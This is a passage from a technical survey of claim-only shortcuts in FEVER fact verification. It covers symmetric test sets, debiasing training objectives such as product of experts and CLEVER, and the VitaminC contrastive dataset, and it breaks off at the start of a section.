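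InferSent with random word embeddings has no outside knowledge, yet it scores 20.8 points above the 33.3% baseline. GloVe embeddings add only 3.2 points. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeed, which is a fair conclusion for InferSent.

This conclusion is less secure for BERT. GloVe embeddings may associate Magic Johnson with basketball, but they are poorly suited to storing facts like a playwright's date of birth, so the 3.2 points are weak evidence of how much a model pretrained on Wikipedia could gain from memory. BERT scored 7.6 points more than the random version, which could reflect both memory and a better grasp of phrasing. Memory's role could also be larger than 7.6 points, because BERT may have remembered the answers to claims whose wording also gave them away.

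Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, list another group's results for the larger version of BERT on FEVER's hidden test set. The model scored 57% when fine-tuned on claims alone and 38% with its pretrained weights frozen. It scored 49% when the group masked names in the claim and passed the frozen model's features to an entailment model. The method built to draw out BERT's memory therefore recovers some information, but it scores lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Schmaltz and Beam attribute the claim-only scores to some combination of stored knowledge and cues, but don't say how much each contributes.

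### The symmetric test set

To take the cues out of the test, Schuster and colleagues built a new one by hand from existing FEVER pairs. The construction goes like this:

1. Start with a FEVER pair. The claim is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", and the evidence is that he played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. The label is "refutes".
2. Write a new claim that contradicts the old one and that the old evidence supports: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers."
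3. Write new evidence that supports the old claim and refutes the new one: he played for the Giants and no other team.
4. Combine each claim with each evidence text.

| | Original evidence (Lakers) | New evidence (Giants) |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim: did not play for the Lakers | Refutes | Supports |
| New claim: played for the Lakers | Supports | Refutes |

Every claim now appears once with each label, so "did not" no longer predicts the label. A rule based only on the claim, or only on the evidence, gets exactly half the pairs right. The set leaves out the "not enough info" (NEI) label, which the researchers considered easy to generate. They started from 239 FEVER pairs (99 supported and 140 refuted) and ended with 956. A set large enough for training would have cost too much, so they re-weighted the existing training examples instead.

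Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the intended labels. One group pairs the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor with new evidence calling him an American actor, and the intended label is "refutes". Under FEVER's rule about dual citizenship, the label should be NEI, so a verifier that correctly applied the rule would be marked wrong.

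All three FEVER-trained verifiers did much worse on the new pairs than on the supported and refuted claims of the development set:

| Verifier | FEVER development set | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

ESIM is the network that NSMN is based on. These scores are little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but they should be compared with 33.3%, because the right-hand column covers only the 717 pairs that contain something new and omits the 239 originals. If a verifier that looks only at the claim gets an original pair right, it must get the original claim wrong with the new evidence. It gets the new claim right with one text and wrong with the other, so it is correct on one of the three new pairs.

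NSMN got all 239 original pairs right because Schuster and colleagues chose them from its successes. Adding them back raises its score to about 69% of the 956 pairs. Whenever NSMN gave a claim the same verdict with both texts, it was right exactly once, so a score of 69% means this happened with at most 62% of the claims. The true share could be much lower, since NSMN could also make errors by misreading the evidence. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) describes the symmetric set as a demonstration that FEVER models mostly rely on cues in the claim. NSMN's score is consistent with that description but doesn't establish that the reliance is as high as "mostly".

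Schmaltz and Beam's verifier, a BERT model with extra layers for retrieving evidence, scored 60.8% on the same 717 pairs. It was right on 81.6% of the pairs that combined a new claim with the original evidence, but on only 50.4% of those with new evidence. New evidence is usually false in the real world, as with Johnson and the Giants, so a model that relies on remembered facts will fail on it, as will one that follows the claim's wording. Schmaltz and Beam suspect the model relies on memory, noting that some edits change what kind of thing the subject is, for instance from a television show to a music album. They add that the edited sentences may not read like normal Wikipedia text.

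### Why later papers report higher scores

Later papers report scores from 55% to 87% for FEVER-trained verifiers on the symmetric set, partly because the set has two versions. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) provide both in their data repository: the version from the paper and a later one, v0.2, which adds new cases and divides them into 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs. When they repeated the BERT experiment, the model averaged 57.5% over five runs on the generated pairs of the first version. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.1% for the same kind of model, which is also consistent with the first version.

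Utama and colleagues tested one FEVER-trained BERT-base model on both versions. It scored 57.9% on the first and 64.4% on the second. Schmaltz and Beam's verifier rose from 60.8% to 70.8%, which they attribute to v0.2 including some of the original, unmodified pairs. The arithmetic bears them out. Both parts of v0.2 divide evenly by four, as they would if they contained complete groups with one original pair in each. Utama and colleagues' model was right on 85.8% of the FEVER development set, and if it did equally well on the originals, its expected score would be

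(85.8 + 3 × 57.9) / 4 ≈ 64.9

which is close to the 64.4% they measured. The model hadn't improved, but the test had become easier.

The highest scores come from the VitaminC study, where Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained two sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, on FEVER alone. They report 81.18% and 87.08% without naming the version, but they must have used the v0.2 test pairs, because these figures match 578 and 620 correct answers out of 712 and don't match a whole number of correct answers out of 717 or 956. *ProoFVer* (2021), which introduces a verifier that builds a step-by-step logical proof, reports 81.7% and also uses a split into development and test pairs. Every model compared in that study scored higher after further fine-tuning on the symmetric development pairs.

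| FEVER-trained verifier | 717 generated pairs, first version | 712 test pairs, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 55.1–58.3% | 64.4% |
| BERT-base with retrieval layers | 60.8% | 70.8% |
| ProoFVer | – | 81.7% |
| ALBERT-base | – | 81.2% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | – | 87.1% |

Of the 23-point gap between BERT's 58% and ALBERT-base's 81%, about 6 points are due to the different test versions and 17 to a real difference between the verifiers. Those 17 points could come from the architecture or from details of training, such as which text was used as evidence for NEI claims. If v0.2 consists of complete groups, ALBERT-base gave the same verdict with both texts on at most 38% of its claims, and ALBERT-xlarge on at most 26%. Both had trained on FEVER's ordinary claims, including those with telltale phrases, so the 2019 result doesn't apply to every model trained on FEVER.

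### Claims from other sources

If the writing procedure put the cues into FEVER, claims produced another way should have fewer of them. Park, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *FAVIQ* with 188,000 claims derived from questions that people had typed into Google. Many of these questions are ambiguous. Someone who asks when the first *Fast and Furious* film was "created" could mean when it was filmed (2000) or released (2001). Pairing each meaning with each year gives two true combinations and two false ones, which a language model turns into sentences.

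This part of the dataset, the A set, applies the symmetric test's balancing to the parts of a claim. "Filmed" appears once in a true claim and once in a false one, and so does "2001". The label depends only on how they are combined, so a model without evidence would have to know already which combination is true. The larger R set comes from unambiguous questions, and its false claims are made from a question-answering system's wrong answers.

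Park and colleagues fine-tuned BART, another pretrained language model, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The task has only two labels, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Dataset | Claim only | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, two labels | 79% | 90% |
| FAVIQ, R set | 59.4% | 74.6% |
| FAVIQ, A set | 51.3% | 64.9% |

On the A set, BART without evidence did barely better than chance, so neither the claims' wording nor the model's memory helped it much. Claims in the R set still give away their labels slightly, perhaps because the question-answering system makes characteristic mistakes, a risk that Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also found much lower LMI values in their data than in FEVER, and the bigrams with the highest values were mostly neutral, such as "of the", though some were tied to dates. When they examined 30 refuted claims from FEVER by hand,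 30% contained an explicit negation, and for 20% they could find no reason anyone would believe the claim, as with "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch".

Training on FEVER also prepares a verifier poorly for real claims, because FEVER's claims are artificial. A verifier trained on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored 61.6% on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, with evidence supplied. Always giving the most common label would score 60.1%. A verifier trained on FAVIQ scored 68.2%.

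Claims checked by professional fact-checkers were not written for a dataset, but they can still contain cues to their labels. Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, trained models on two collections of such claims. Models given only the claim reached a macro-F1 of 46 on RAW-FC, which has three labels, and 24 on LIAR-RAW, which has six. Random guessing would score roughly 33 and 17, so the claims give away something about their labels, but much less than FEVER's do.

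The scores rose to 88 on RAW-FC and 54 on LIAR-RAW when the verifier received arguments for and against the claim, which a Llama model wrote from the evidence. This rise overstates what the evidence contributes, because Llama wrote the supporting or refuting argument from its own knowledge when a claim had no evidence for that side. On the LIAR-RAW claims with no evidence, the verifier reached 48, twice the overall claim-only score. Models fine-tuned on the raw evidence sentences instead of Llama's arguments reached at most 66 on RAW-FC and 30 on LIAR-RAW.

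On AVeriTeC, which has four possible verdicts, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a score of 53.2% for GPT-4o with no evidence. A fact-checking system built on the same model scored 72.4% using web articles. The 53.2% is hard to interpret because fact-checkers tend to pick claims they suspect are false, so always answering "refuted" might score just as well. It also isn't comparable with the fine-tuned BERT's 61.7% on FEVER, since GPT-4o may remember published fact-checks of the same claims.

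## Changing the training objective

Schuster and colleagues also tried to weaken the shortcut by changing how a verifier learns from FEVER. Later researchers did the same with different formulas, and most of their methods use a claim-only classifier to find examples whose label can be predicted from the claim's wording.

We can compare the methods on two invented training claims that both contain "did not". The evidence refutes one (the typical claim) and supports the other (the exception). The claim-only classifier gives each claim an 80% probability of "refutes", 10% of "supports" and 10% of NEI. Below, p_B is the claim-only classifier's probability for a verdict, p_M is the verifier's, and y* is the annotators' label.

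### Re-weighting the examples

Schuster and colleagues give each training example i an extra weight α_i, which is never negative, so that the training loss becomes

Σ_i (1 + α_i) · loss_i

They choose the weights before training. For each phrase w and label c, they compute the weighted share of claims containing w that have label c:

b(w, c) = Σ (1 + α_i) over claims with w and label c / Σ (1 + α_i) over all claims with w

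They then look for weights that minimise the sum, over all phrases, of the largest b(w, c), plus a penalty on large weights. The sum is smallest when every phrase is equally common with all three labels.

Suppose 100 claims contain "did not", of which 83 are refuted, 9 supported and 8 NEI. If each supported claim counts 9.2 times and each NEI claim 10.4 times, each label has a total weight of about 83, and the phrase no longer predicts the label. On the real data, the weights cut the refuted share of claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%, and of claims containing "failed to" from 88% to 33%.

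BERT's accuracy on the generated symmetric pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM had a similar gain on the symmetric pairs, from 55.9% to 59.3%, but a larger drop on FEVER, from 80.8% to 76.0%. One likely reason for the modest gains is that the verifier has few exceptions to learn from, however heavily they are weighted. In the invented example, 17 claims carry two thirds of the weight. The method also balances only phrases, so it misses any cue that isn't a fixed string of words.

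### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, replaced the phrase counts with a small claim-only network, trained alongside the verifier. In their first method, product of experts, the two models answer together during training:

p_C(y) = p_B(y) · p_M(y) / Σ_k p_B(k) · p_M(k)

The loss is −log p_C(y*). After training, the developer discards the claim-only network and uses the verifier alone.

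Suppose the verifier gives each verdict a probability of one third at the start of training. For the typical claim, the combined probability of "refutes" is already 0.8, so the loss is 0.22 instead of the 1.10 it would be in ordinary training. For the exception, the combined probability of "supports" is 0.1, so the loss is 2.30. The correction to the verifier's score for the right label is 1 − p_C(y*), which is 0.2 for the typical claim and 0.9 for the exception, compared with 0.67 for both in ordinary training. The verifier therefore learns little from examples whose label can be predicted from the claim alone.

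Under this formula, if the combined model matches the true probabilities p(y | c, e), the verifier's own output must be proportional to p(y | c, e) / p_B(y), which measures how much the evidence changes the odds. If the claim-only network is overconfident, dividing by its prediction p_B(y) overcorrects, and the verifier becomes biased against the label that the claim's wording suggests.

Their second method, debiased focal loss, leaves the verifier's predictions alone and shrinks the loss directly:

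loss = −(1 − p_B(y*))^γ · log p_M(y*)

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2, which multiplies the loss on the typical claim by 0.2² = 0.04 and the loss on the exception by 0.9² = 0.81, a weight about twenty times as large.

A higher γ makes the model rely less on the shortcut but also lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, especially for weaker models. On SNLI, debiased focal loss raised InferSent's accuracy on hard examples from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered it on the full test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard examples and lost only one point on the full set.

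### Confidence regularisation

Product-of-experts training does little to reward a verifier for getting typical claims right. Utama and colleagues found that, in one such model trained on NLI data, most of the lost accuracy came from typical examples. Adding the biased model back at test time restored the accuracy but brought back the original weakness.

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but lowers the confidence the verifier should have in its answer. They first train a teacher, an ordinary verifier of the same kind. For each example, they take the teacher's probabilities t and the claim-only probability of the correct label, β = p_B(y*), and compute softened targets:

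s(y) = t(y)^(1−β) / Σ_k t(k)^(1−β)

A new verifier then learns to match s instead of the annotators' label. When β is 0, s equals the teacher's probabilities, and as β approaches 1, all three verdicts become equally likely.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. For the typical claim, β is 0.8 and the exponent is 0.2, so the targets become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. For the exception, β is 0.1 and the target for the correct label only falls to 0.87. The verifier still learns to favor "Refutes" for the typical claim, but with less confidence.

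This was the only method in their comparison that didn't reduce accuracy on FEVER. It can fail when nearly all the data contains the shortcut. In a paraphrase dataset where word overlap alone solved almost 80% of the training examples, most targets were close to uniform, and accuracy on ordinary examples dropped.

### Subtracting the claim at test time

CLEVER, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, changes how the verifier predicts rather than how it learns. They train a claim-only BERT and a full BERT separately, both with the ordinary loss, and subtract one output from the other:

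O_u = O_{c,e} − O_c

O_{c,e} is the full model's output and O_c is the claim-only model's. O_c is meant to answer the counterfactual question of what the model would predict if it had received only the claim. Subtracting O_c from O_{c,e} should leave the contribution of the evidence.

In one example, the claim and the evidence both list states where electrocution is optional, but one includes Idaho and the other Virginia. The claim-only model gives "supports" a probability of 0.98, and the full model gives it 0.89. Subtracting the claim-only model's probabilities from the full model's gives −0.09 for "supports" and +0.09 for "refutes". A softmax turns these into 0.46 and 0.54, so the verdict changes to "refutes", which is correct.

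With only two verdicts, the rule chooses whichever one became more likely when the evidence was added. This works well when a strong cue hides a small but correct response to the evidence, but it fails when the cue and the evidence agree. Suppose the evidence supports the claim, and the claim-only model gives "supports" a probability of 0.98 while the full model gives it 0.95. CLEVER then answers "refutes", although both models were right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with a claim about which islands belong to Scandinavia. Its wording contains no obvious cue, and the subtraction removed useful information instead of bias. They don't report accuracy on the ordinary FEVER development set, where such mistakes would show.

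CLEVER reportedly raises accuracy from 78.1% to 90.2% on FEVER-Hard, a set of development examples that a claim-only model gets wrong. This result is less impressive than it looks, because CLEVER can't do worse than the full model on these examples if the same claim-only model was used to select them. The claim-only probability of the correct verdict is below one half on every example. When the full model is right, its probability for that verdict is above one half, so the evidence raised the probability and CLEVER is right too.

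On a separate adversarial set, which other researchers wrote to fool FEVER systems, CLEVER scored 68.3%, product of experts 67.2%, and ordinary BERT 61.9%. CLEVER's lead of about one point over product of experts is within the variation between runs. On FEVER-Hard, its lead is nearly ten points.

### The results side by side

All the models below are BERT except the two marked ESIM. Learned-mixin is a variant of product of experts in which the model learns when to rely on the claim-only prediction.

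| Study | Training method | FEVER development set | 717 generated pairs, first version | Test pairs, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Ordinary | 86.2% | 58.3% | – |
| | Re-weighting | 84.6% | 61.6% | – |
| | ESIM, ordinary | 80.8% | 55.9% | – |
| | ESIM, re-weighting | 76.0% | 59.3% | – |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 86.0% | 56.5% | – |
| | Debiased focal loss | 83.1% | 64.0% | – |
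| | Product of experts | 86.5% | 66.3% | – |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| | Re-weighting | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| | Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| | Learned-mixin | 83.1% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| | Confidence regularisation | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Ordinary | – | 72.1% | – |
| | Re-weighting | – | 73.4% | – |
| | Product of experts | – | 76.4% | – |
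| | CLEVER | – | 84.7% | – |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues don't name their version of the symmetric set, but their score for ordinary BERT fits the first one.

Product of experts gained 9.8 points in the study that proposed it for FEVER, but only 3.8 and 4.4 when other groups ran it. Its effect on ordinary accuracy is also uncertain. The 86.5% would mean that it lost no accuracy, but *Learning from others' mistakes* lists the same model at 84.5%, and Utama and colleagues measured a drop of 2.5 points. A safer estimate is a gain of about four points on the generated pairs and some loss on FEVER.

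CLEVER's 84.7% isn't comparable with the scores above it, because Xu and colleagues left the NEI examples out of training. Their models therefore can't wrongly answer NEI on these pairs, as a verifier trained on three labels can. This probably explains much of why their ordinary BERT scored 72.1%, some 14 points higher than in the other studies. CLEVER improved on that BERT by 12.6 points.

The generated pairs also favour any method that predicts against the wording of the claim. Because they leave out the original pairs, a rule that always predicted the opposite of a good claim-only classifier would be right on every original claim paired with its new evidence, and on one of the two pairs for every new claim. It could score up to 67% without using any evidence, which is higher than every debiased model in the first three studies. On v0.2, which appears to include the original pairs, the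 same rule would score about 50%. In the experiments by Utama and colleagues, the gain from product of experts fell from 3.8 points on the first version to 1.1 on v0.2, while the gain from confidence regularisation fell from 2.6 to 1.8. Part of the apparent improvement from product of experts may therefore be overcorrection.

No rule based on the claim alone can score above 67% on the generated pairs, yet the ordinary two-label BERT scored 72.1%, so it must have used the evidence. CLEVER reaches 84.7% without altering that model, only by comparing its output with a claim-only baseline. When the ordinary model's verdict was wrong, the evidence must often have moved its probabilities in the right direction, but too weakly to overcome the cue.

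Changing the model helped more than changing the objective. The ordinary ALBERT-base verifier from the VitaminC study scored 81.2% on the v0.2 pairs, while the best debiased BERT in the table scored 66.5%.

### Is the claim-only signal always bias?

Product of experts and debiased focal loss depend on the assumption that if a claim-only classifier can solve an example, the full verifier will solve it the same way and learn nothing useful from it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They took the FEVER examples that both a claim-only BERT and a full BERT labelled correctly, which made up 63% of their validation set. To find how important each word was to each model, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much the model's score for the correct label changed. They then measured how similar the two models' word importances were.

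To set the similarity threshold, two annotators judged 250 examples for each combination of dataset and biased model. At that threshold, the two BERTs relied on clearly different words in about a third of the examples. In one example, the claim-only model relied on the word "only", while the full model also used the conflict between "podcast" in the claim and "film" in the evidence. A method that down-weights this example gives less weight to a case where the verifier was already comparing the claim and the evidence.

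The full and claim-only models relied on different words most often for supported claims and least often for refuted ones, where they tended to rely on the same words. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest reducing the weight of supported claims less. They also warn that a verifier that uses different words may have found another shortcut.

The opposite caution applies to the other two thirds. The comparison covers only the words of the claim, and any competent verifier should depend on "not" because it reverses what the evidence has to show. Two models can both depend on "not" even if one has learned that negated claims tend to be false and the other checks the negation against the evidence.

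Whether to remove the signal also depends on where the verifier will be used. If negated claims are usually false there too, the cue improves accuracy when the evidence is hard to read. But a prediction based on the cue still relies on the claim instead of the evidence, and the cue becomes harmful as soon as the evidence changes or the claims come from other writers.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

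A claim-only classifier captures only shortcuts in the claim. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues showed this limit when they used product of experts to train an NLI model against cues in the hypothesis. They tested it on HANS, a set of examples where shared words suggest the wrong answer, and it scored 60.4%, slightly below an ordinary model's 61.9%. The score rose to 68.0% when they combined two biased models, one for hypothesis cues and one for word overlap, but this required knowing about both shortcuts in advance.

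*Learning from others' mistakes* replaces the claim-only classifier with TinyBERT, a very small network that receives both the claim and the evidence, on the assumption that a weak model learns whatever is easiest, which is often a shortcut. Using TinyBERT in a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs from 55.1% to 60.0%, but lowered it on FEVER from 85.6% to 82.0%. Adding the ordinary loss restored nearly all of the FEVER accuracy but lost almost half of the gain on the generated pairs.

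A weak model may also learn easy but legitimate parts of the task, and the product then makes the verifier less likely to use them. Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that the full BERT and TinyBERT relied on different words in close to half of the FEVER examples that both solved. TinyBERT is therefore a poorer guide to the verifier's shortcuts than the claim-only model.

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) trains a separate weak model for each label, so that a cue for "refutes" isn't confused with a cue for "supports". It reports 85.6% on FEVER and 68.1% on the symmetric set. If the symmetric-set figure is for v0.2, it is only slightly better than the results of methods designed around a known shortcut.

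Even when these methods change the verdicts, they may not remove the shortcut from the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that debiasing makes the biased features easier to extract from a model's representations. Fine-tuning such a model again on ordinary data could bring the shortcut back.

### Use with larger language models

Few researchers have applied these training methods to verifiers built on large language models. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) still used BERT-base. The method finds the words that most influence a prediction, masks them more often in examples that look easy to solve by shortcut, and penalises the verifier if its prediction changes. It raised accuracy from 55.1% to 59.2% on the first version of the symmetric set and from 63.1% to 66.4% on the second. Always masking the words gave no gain on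 the first version. Li and colleagues point out that an influential word may be essential to the meaning.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies its method to SNLI rather than to claim verification. The model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45%, while its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

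Context-aware decoding, described in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), is a closer counterpart in language models to CLEVER's subtraction. It runs a model with and without a passage and uses the difference to estimate what the passage contributes. According to the review, this can favor an implausible answer whose probability without the passage is very small. For example, a method that compares only ratios would choose a verdict that rises from 0.1% to 1% over one that rises from 90% to 95%, because the first becomes ten times as likely. Such decoders therefore need a rule that excludes answers that are unlikely even with the passage.

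Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two such decoders in *CUB*, a comparison of seven techniques on eleven language models. One of the tasks was DRUID, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web. With GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, the decoder COIECD raised the share of verdicts that followed the evidence from 7.3% to 21.3% when the evidence conflicted with the model's memory, but lowered it from 80.9% to 69.8% when there was no conflict. The other decoder, ACD, made the model follow conflicting evidence less often. None of the seven techniques changed the average DRUID result much across all the models and kinds of evidence.

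Subtraction makes less sense for a large model, because its claim-only verdict may reflect knowledge rather than quirks in how FEVER's claims were written. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to judge claims from fact-checking sources without giving them evidence. Five were right on at least 60% of the claims. Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7%, but Mistral-7B was right on only 14.7%.

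Sun and colleagues therefore choose between the two verdicts instead of subtracting one from the other. They run the model five times with the evidence and five times without it, and measure how much the probability of "true" varies in each set:

JSD = H(average probability) − average of H(each probability)

H is the entropy, which for two outcomes is 1 when each has probability 0.5 and 0 when one is certain. If two runs with evidence give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and JSD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If two runs without evidence both give 0.9, JSD is 0. The claim-only verdict is more stable by 0.53, well above the threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, so the method uses it instead of the verdict based on evidence.

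This gave the highest overall accuracy for four of the six models compared. But in half of the tests, the researchers supplied evidence they had deliberately made false, and they counted a verdict as correct if it matched the real world. A verifier that judged each claim by its evidence, as FEVER requires, would lose points on those tests.

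## What contrastive evidence pairs rule out

The methods that change the training objective reweight FEVER's examples. The alternative is to change the examples themselves. If a claim appears in the training data with two nearly identical evidence texts that require different verdicts, the verifier can't determine the right verdict from the claim's wording alone. Schuster and colleagues used this design in 2019, but only for a small test set. Two of them were on the team that used it to build a training set in 2021.

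### Contrastive data and contrastive loss

The word "contrastive" also describes a kind of training objective, which is a different thing. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the standard version for labelled data. A network turns each example i into a vector z_i, and the loss on that example is

loss_i = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} log( exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) )

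P(i) is the set of other examples in the batch with the same label, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near examples from far ones. The loss falls when z_i moves closer to examples with the same label and away from the rest. Khosla and colleagues used it to classify photographs.

This formula does not require the two-text design. Applied to FEVER's ordinary data, it would pull all the refuted examples together, and a network could do much of that by detecting "did not". The shortcut would reduce this loss just as it reduces the usual one.

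*MultiCheck* (2025), a verifier for claims with text and images, adds a different kind of contrastive loss to the usual loss, with a weight of 0.1. This contrastive loss pulls each claim towards its own evidence document and away from the other documents in the batch. It doesn't depend on whether the document supports or refutes the claim, so if the other documents are about other subjects, the model can lower it by matching topics alone.

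Training on contrastive data doesn't require a special loss, and the verifiers trained on it below are ordinary classifiers. Researchers sometimes combine contrastive data with a special loss, with mixed results. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) re-examine an experiment on a reading-comprehension dataset with paired questions. Adding an objective that considers the questions in a pair together raised the share of pairs with both questions answered correctly from 52.1% to 64.7%. In Johnson and Marasović's own experiments with a dataset about negation, a similar objective made little difference.

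### Building VitaminC

VitaminC takes most of its pairs from Wikipedia's edit history, where a sentence before and after a correction is often nearly the same text with a different fact in it. Schuster and colleagues built the dataset in five steps:

1. They collected the 5,000 most-viewed English articles, the articles those linked to and all the articles used in FEVER, with up to 500 recent revisions of each. In May 2020 they added every article on COVID-19. This gave about 200 million revisions.
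2. Most edits only fix grammar or rephrase. A BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact.
3. Annotators read these and confirmed a factual change in 107,056 of them, or 35%.
4. A group of 70 native English speakers wrote claims about each change. Where possible they wrote two opposed claims, one true of the old sentence and false of the new, the other the reverse.
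5. To cover facts that rarely change, annotators also invented revisions. They took a FEVER claim and its evidence, edited the evidence so that the verdict reversed, and wrote an opposed claim, following the design of the 2019 symmetric test set.

One real revision updated the worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius hybrids:

| | Before: 4.7 million sold, 66.8% of Toyota hybrid sales | After: 5.264 million sold, 65.4% |
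|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: less than 5 million, over 65.5% | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim 2: more than 5 million, less than 65.5% | Refutes | Supports |

The claim writers gave limits instead of exact figures because they were instructed to avoid copying phrases and values from the evidence. A claim that repeated "4.7 million" would share more words with the sentence that supports it than with the one that refutes it.

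Some edits add a fact or delete one without putting anything in its place. For these the annotators wrote a single claim, and when neither version of a sentence contradicted a claim, the second label was NEI (not enough information). The invented revisions have no NEI labels. The test portion shows the resulting balance:

| Test pairs | Supports | Refutes | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real revisions | 17,306 | 9,907 | 7,268 |
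| Invented revisions | 10,358 | 10,358 | 0 |

Real revisions account for 325,724 pairs and invented ones for 163,180. In a sample of 100 claims from each group, 48% of the claims about real revisions concerned quantities, compared with 9% of those about invented revisions. Most of the claims about invented revisions concerned people and other named things. When three more annotators labelled 2,000 pairs, agreement was about as good as on FEVER (a Fleiss kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.68).

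### Why the claim alone can't score above 50%

A claim-only rule gives a claim the same verdict every time, whatever evidence comes with it. Let n(c, y) be the number of times claim c appears in a dataset with label y, and let N be the total number of pairs. For each claim, the best such a rule can do is choose that claim's most common label, so its highest possible accuracy is

Σ_c max_y n(c, y) / N

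If every claim appears exactly twice, with two different labels, the largest n(c, y) is 1 for every claim. The sum is then the number of claims, N/2, so the limit is 50%. Guessing at random doesn't raise this limit. If the rule answers "supports" with probability p and "refutes" with probability q, it gets p + q of the two texts right on average, and p + q can't exceed 1.

The proof applies to any rule that gives one answer per claim, however the rule works. This includes a list of telltale phrases, a large neural network, and a model that answers from a perfect memory of the facts.

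It also holds when one of the two labels is NEI, since the labels still differ. But every claim in the real part of VitaminC has a supporting text, so a rule that always answers "supports" scores about 50%. This makes the baseline about 50% rather than 33%, even though there are three labels. Schuster and colleagues trained a claim-only classifier on the real revisions, and it scored 50%, the same as the baseline. The claim-only BERT had beaten FEVER's baseline by 28 points.

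The limit depends on keeping the pairs whole, which is easy to get wrong. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, selected the test examples in which an edit had changed a number, and dropped the NEI label. That left 5,227 complete pairs and 1,433 examples without a partner, nearly all of them labelled "supports", probably because the missing half had been NEI. As a result, always answering "supports" scores 6,650 out of 11,887, or 56%. A bigger problem was that their training software deleted examples with repeated claims as duplicates, which cut a sample of 16,000 to 7,987 and removed one text from every pair. They changed it to treat two examples as duplicates only if the labels also matched.

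The same reasoning applies to the training loss. Suppose a verifier gives "supports" a probability p based only on the claim, and "refutes" the remaining 1 − p. Over the two texts its loss is

−log p − log(1 − p)

If a verifier ignores the evidence, it assigns the same probability p to a claim being supported by either text in a contrastive pair, so its total loss on the pair is −ln p − ln(1 − p). This loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.39. If a cue in the claim moves the verifier to p = 0.8, its loss on one text falls to 0.22 but its loss on the other rises to 1.61, for a total of 1.83. Training therefore discourages any preference based on the claim alone, and the verifier can get below 1.39 only by treating the two texts differently. The debiasing methods had to estimate how strong a cue was before correcting for it, whereas paired data removes the reward for using the cue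 without anyone having to identify it.

### When the evidence alone gives the verdict away

Rules that use only the evidence have the same 50% limit if each evidence text also appears with two different labels. This happens with every revision that has two opposed claims, because each version of the sentence supports one claim and refutes the other, as the columns of the Prius table show.

A revision with a single claim gives no such protection. Suppose an editor adds "and opened in 1932" to a sentence about a bridge, and the only claim is that the bridge opened before 1940. The old sentence appears once, labeled NEI, and the new one once, labeled "supports". If many revisions follow this pattern, a verifier could learn that longer sentences, or sentences containing a date, tend to support any claim paired with them. The claim-only limit still holds, because the claim appears with both labels.

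Such revisions are common. If each of the 107,056 real revisions produced either two claims and four pairs or one claim and two pairs, the total of 325,724 pairs implies

- 55,806 revisions with two claims
- 51,250 revisions with one claim

Close to half of the real revisions therefore had only one claim. A rule that knew the best answer for every sentence could get one pair right for each of the 214,112 sentence versions, which is 66% of all pairs. A real classifier would be much less accurate on unfamiliar articles, but the design doesn't rule out some gain from the evidence alone.

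Neither limit applies to patterns that involve the claim and the evidence together, like the matching code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI.

### What accuracy implies about pairs

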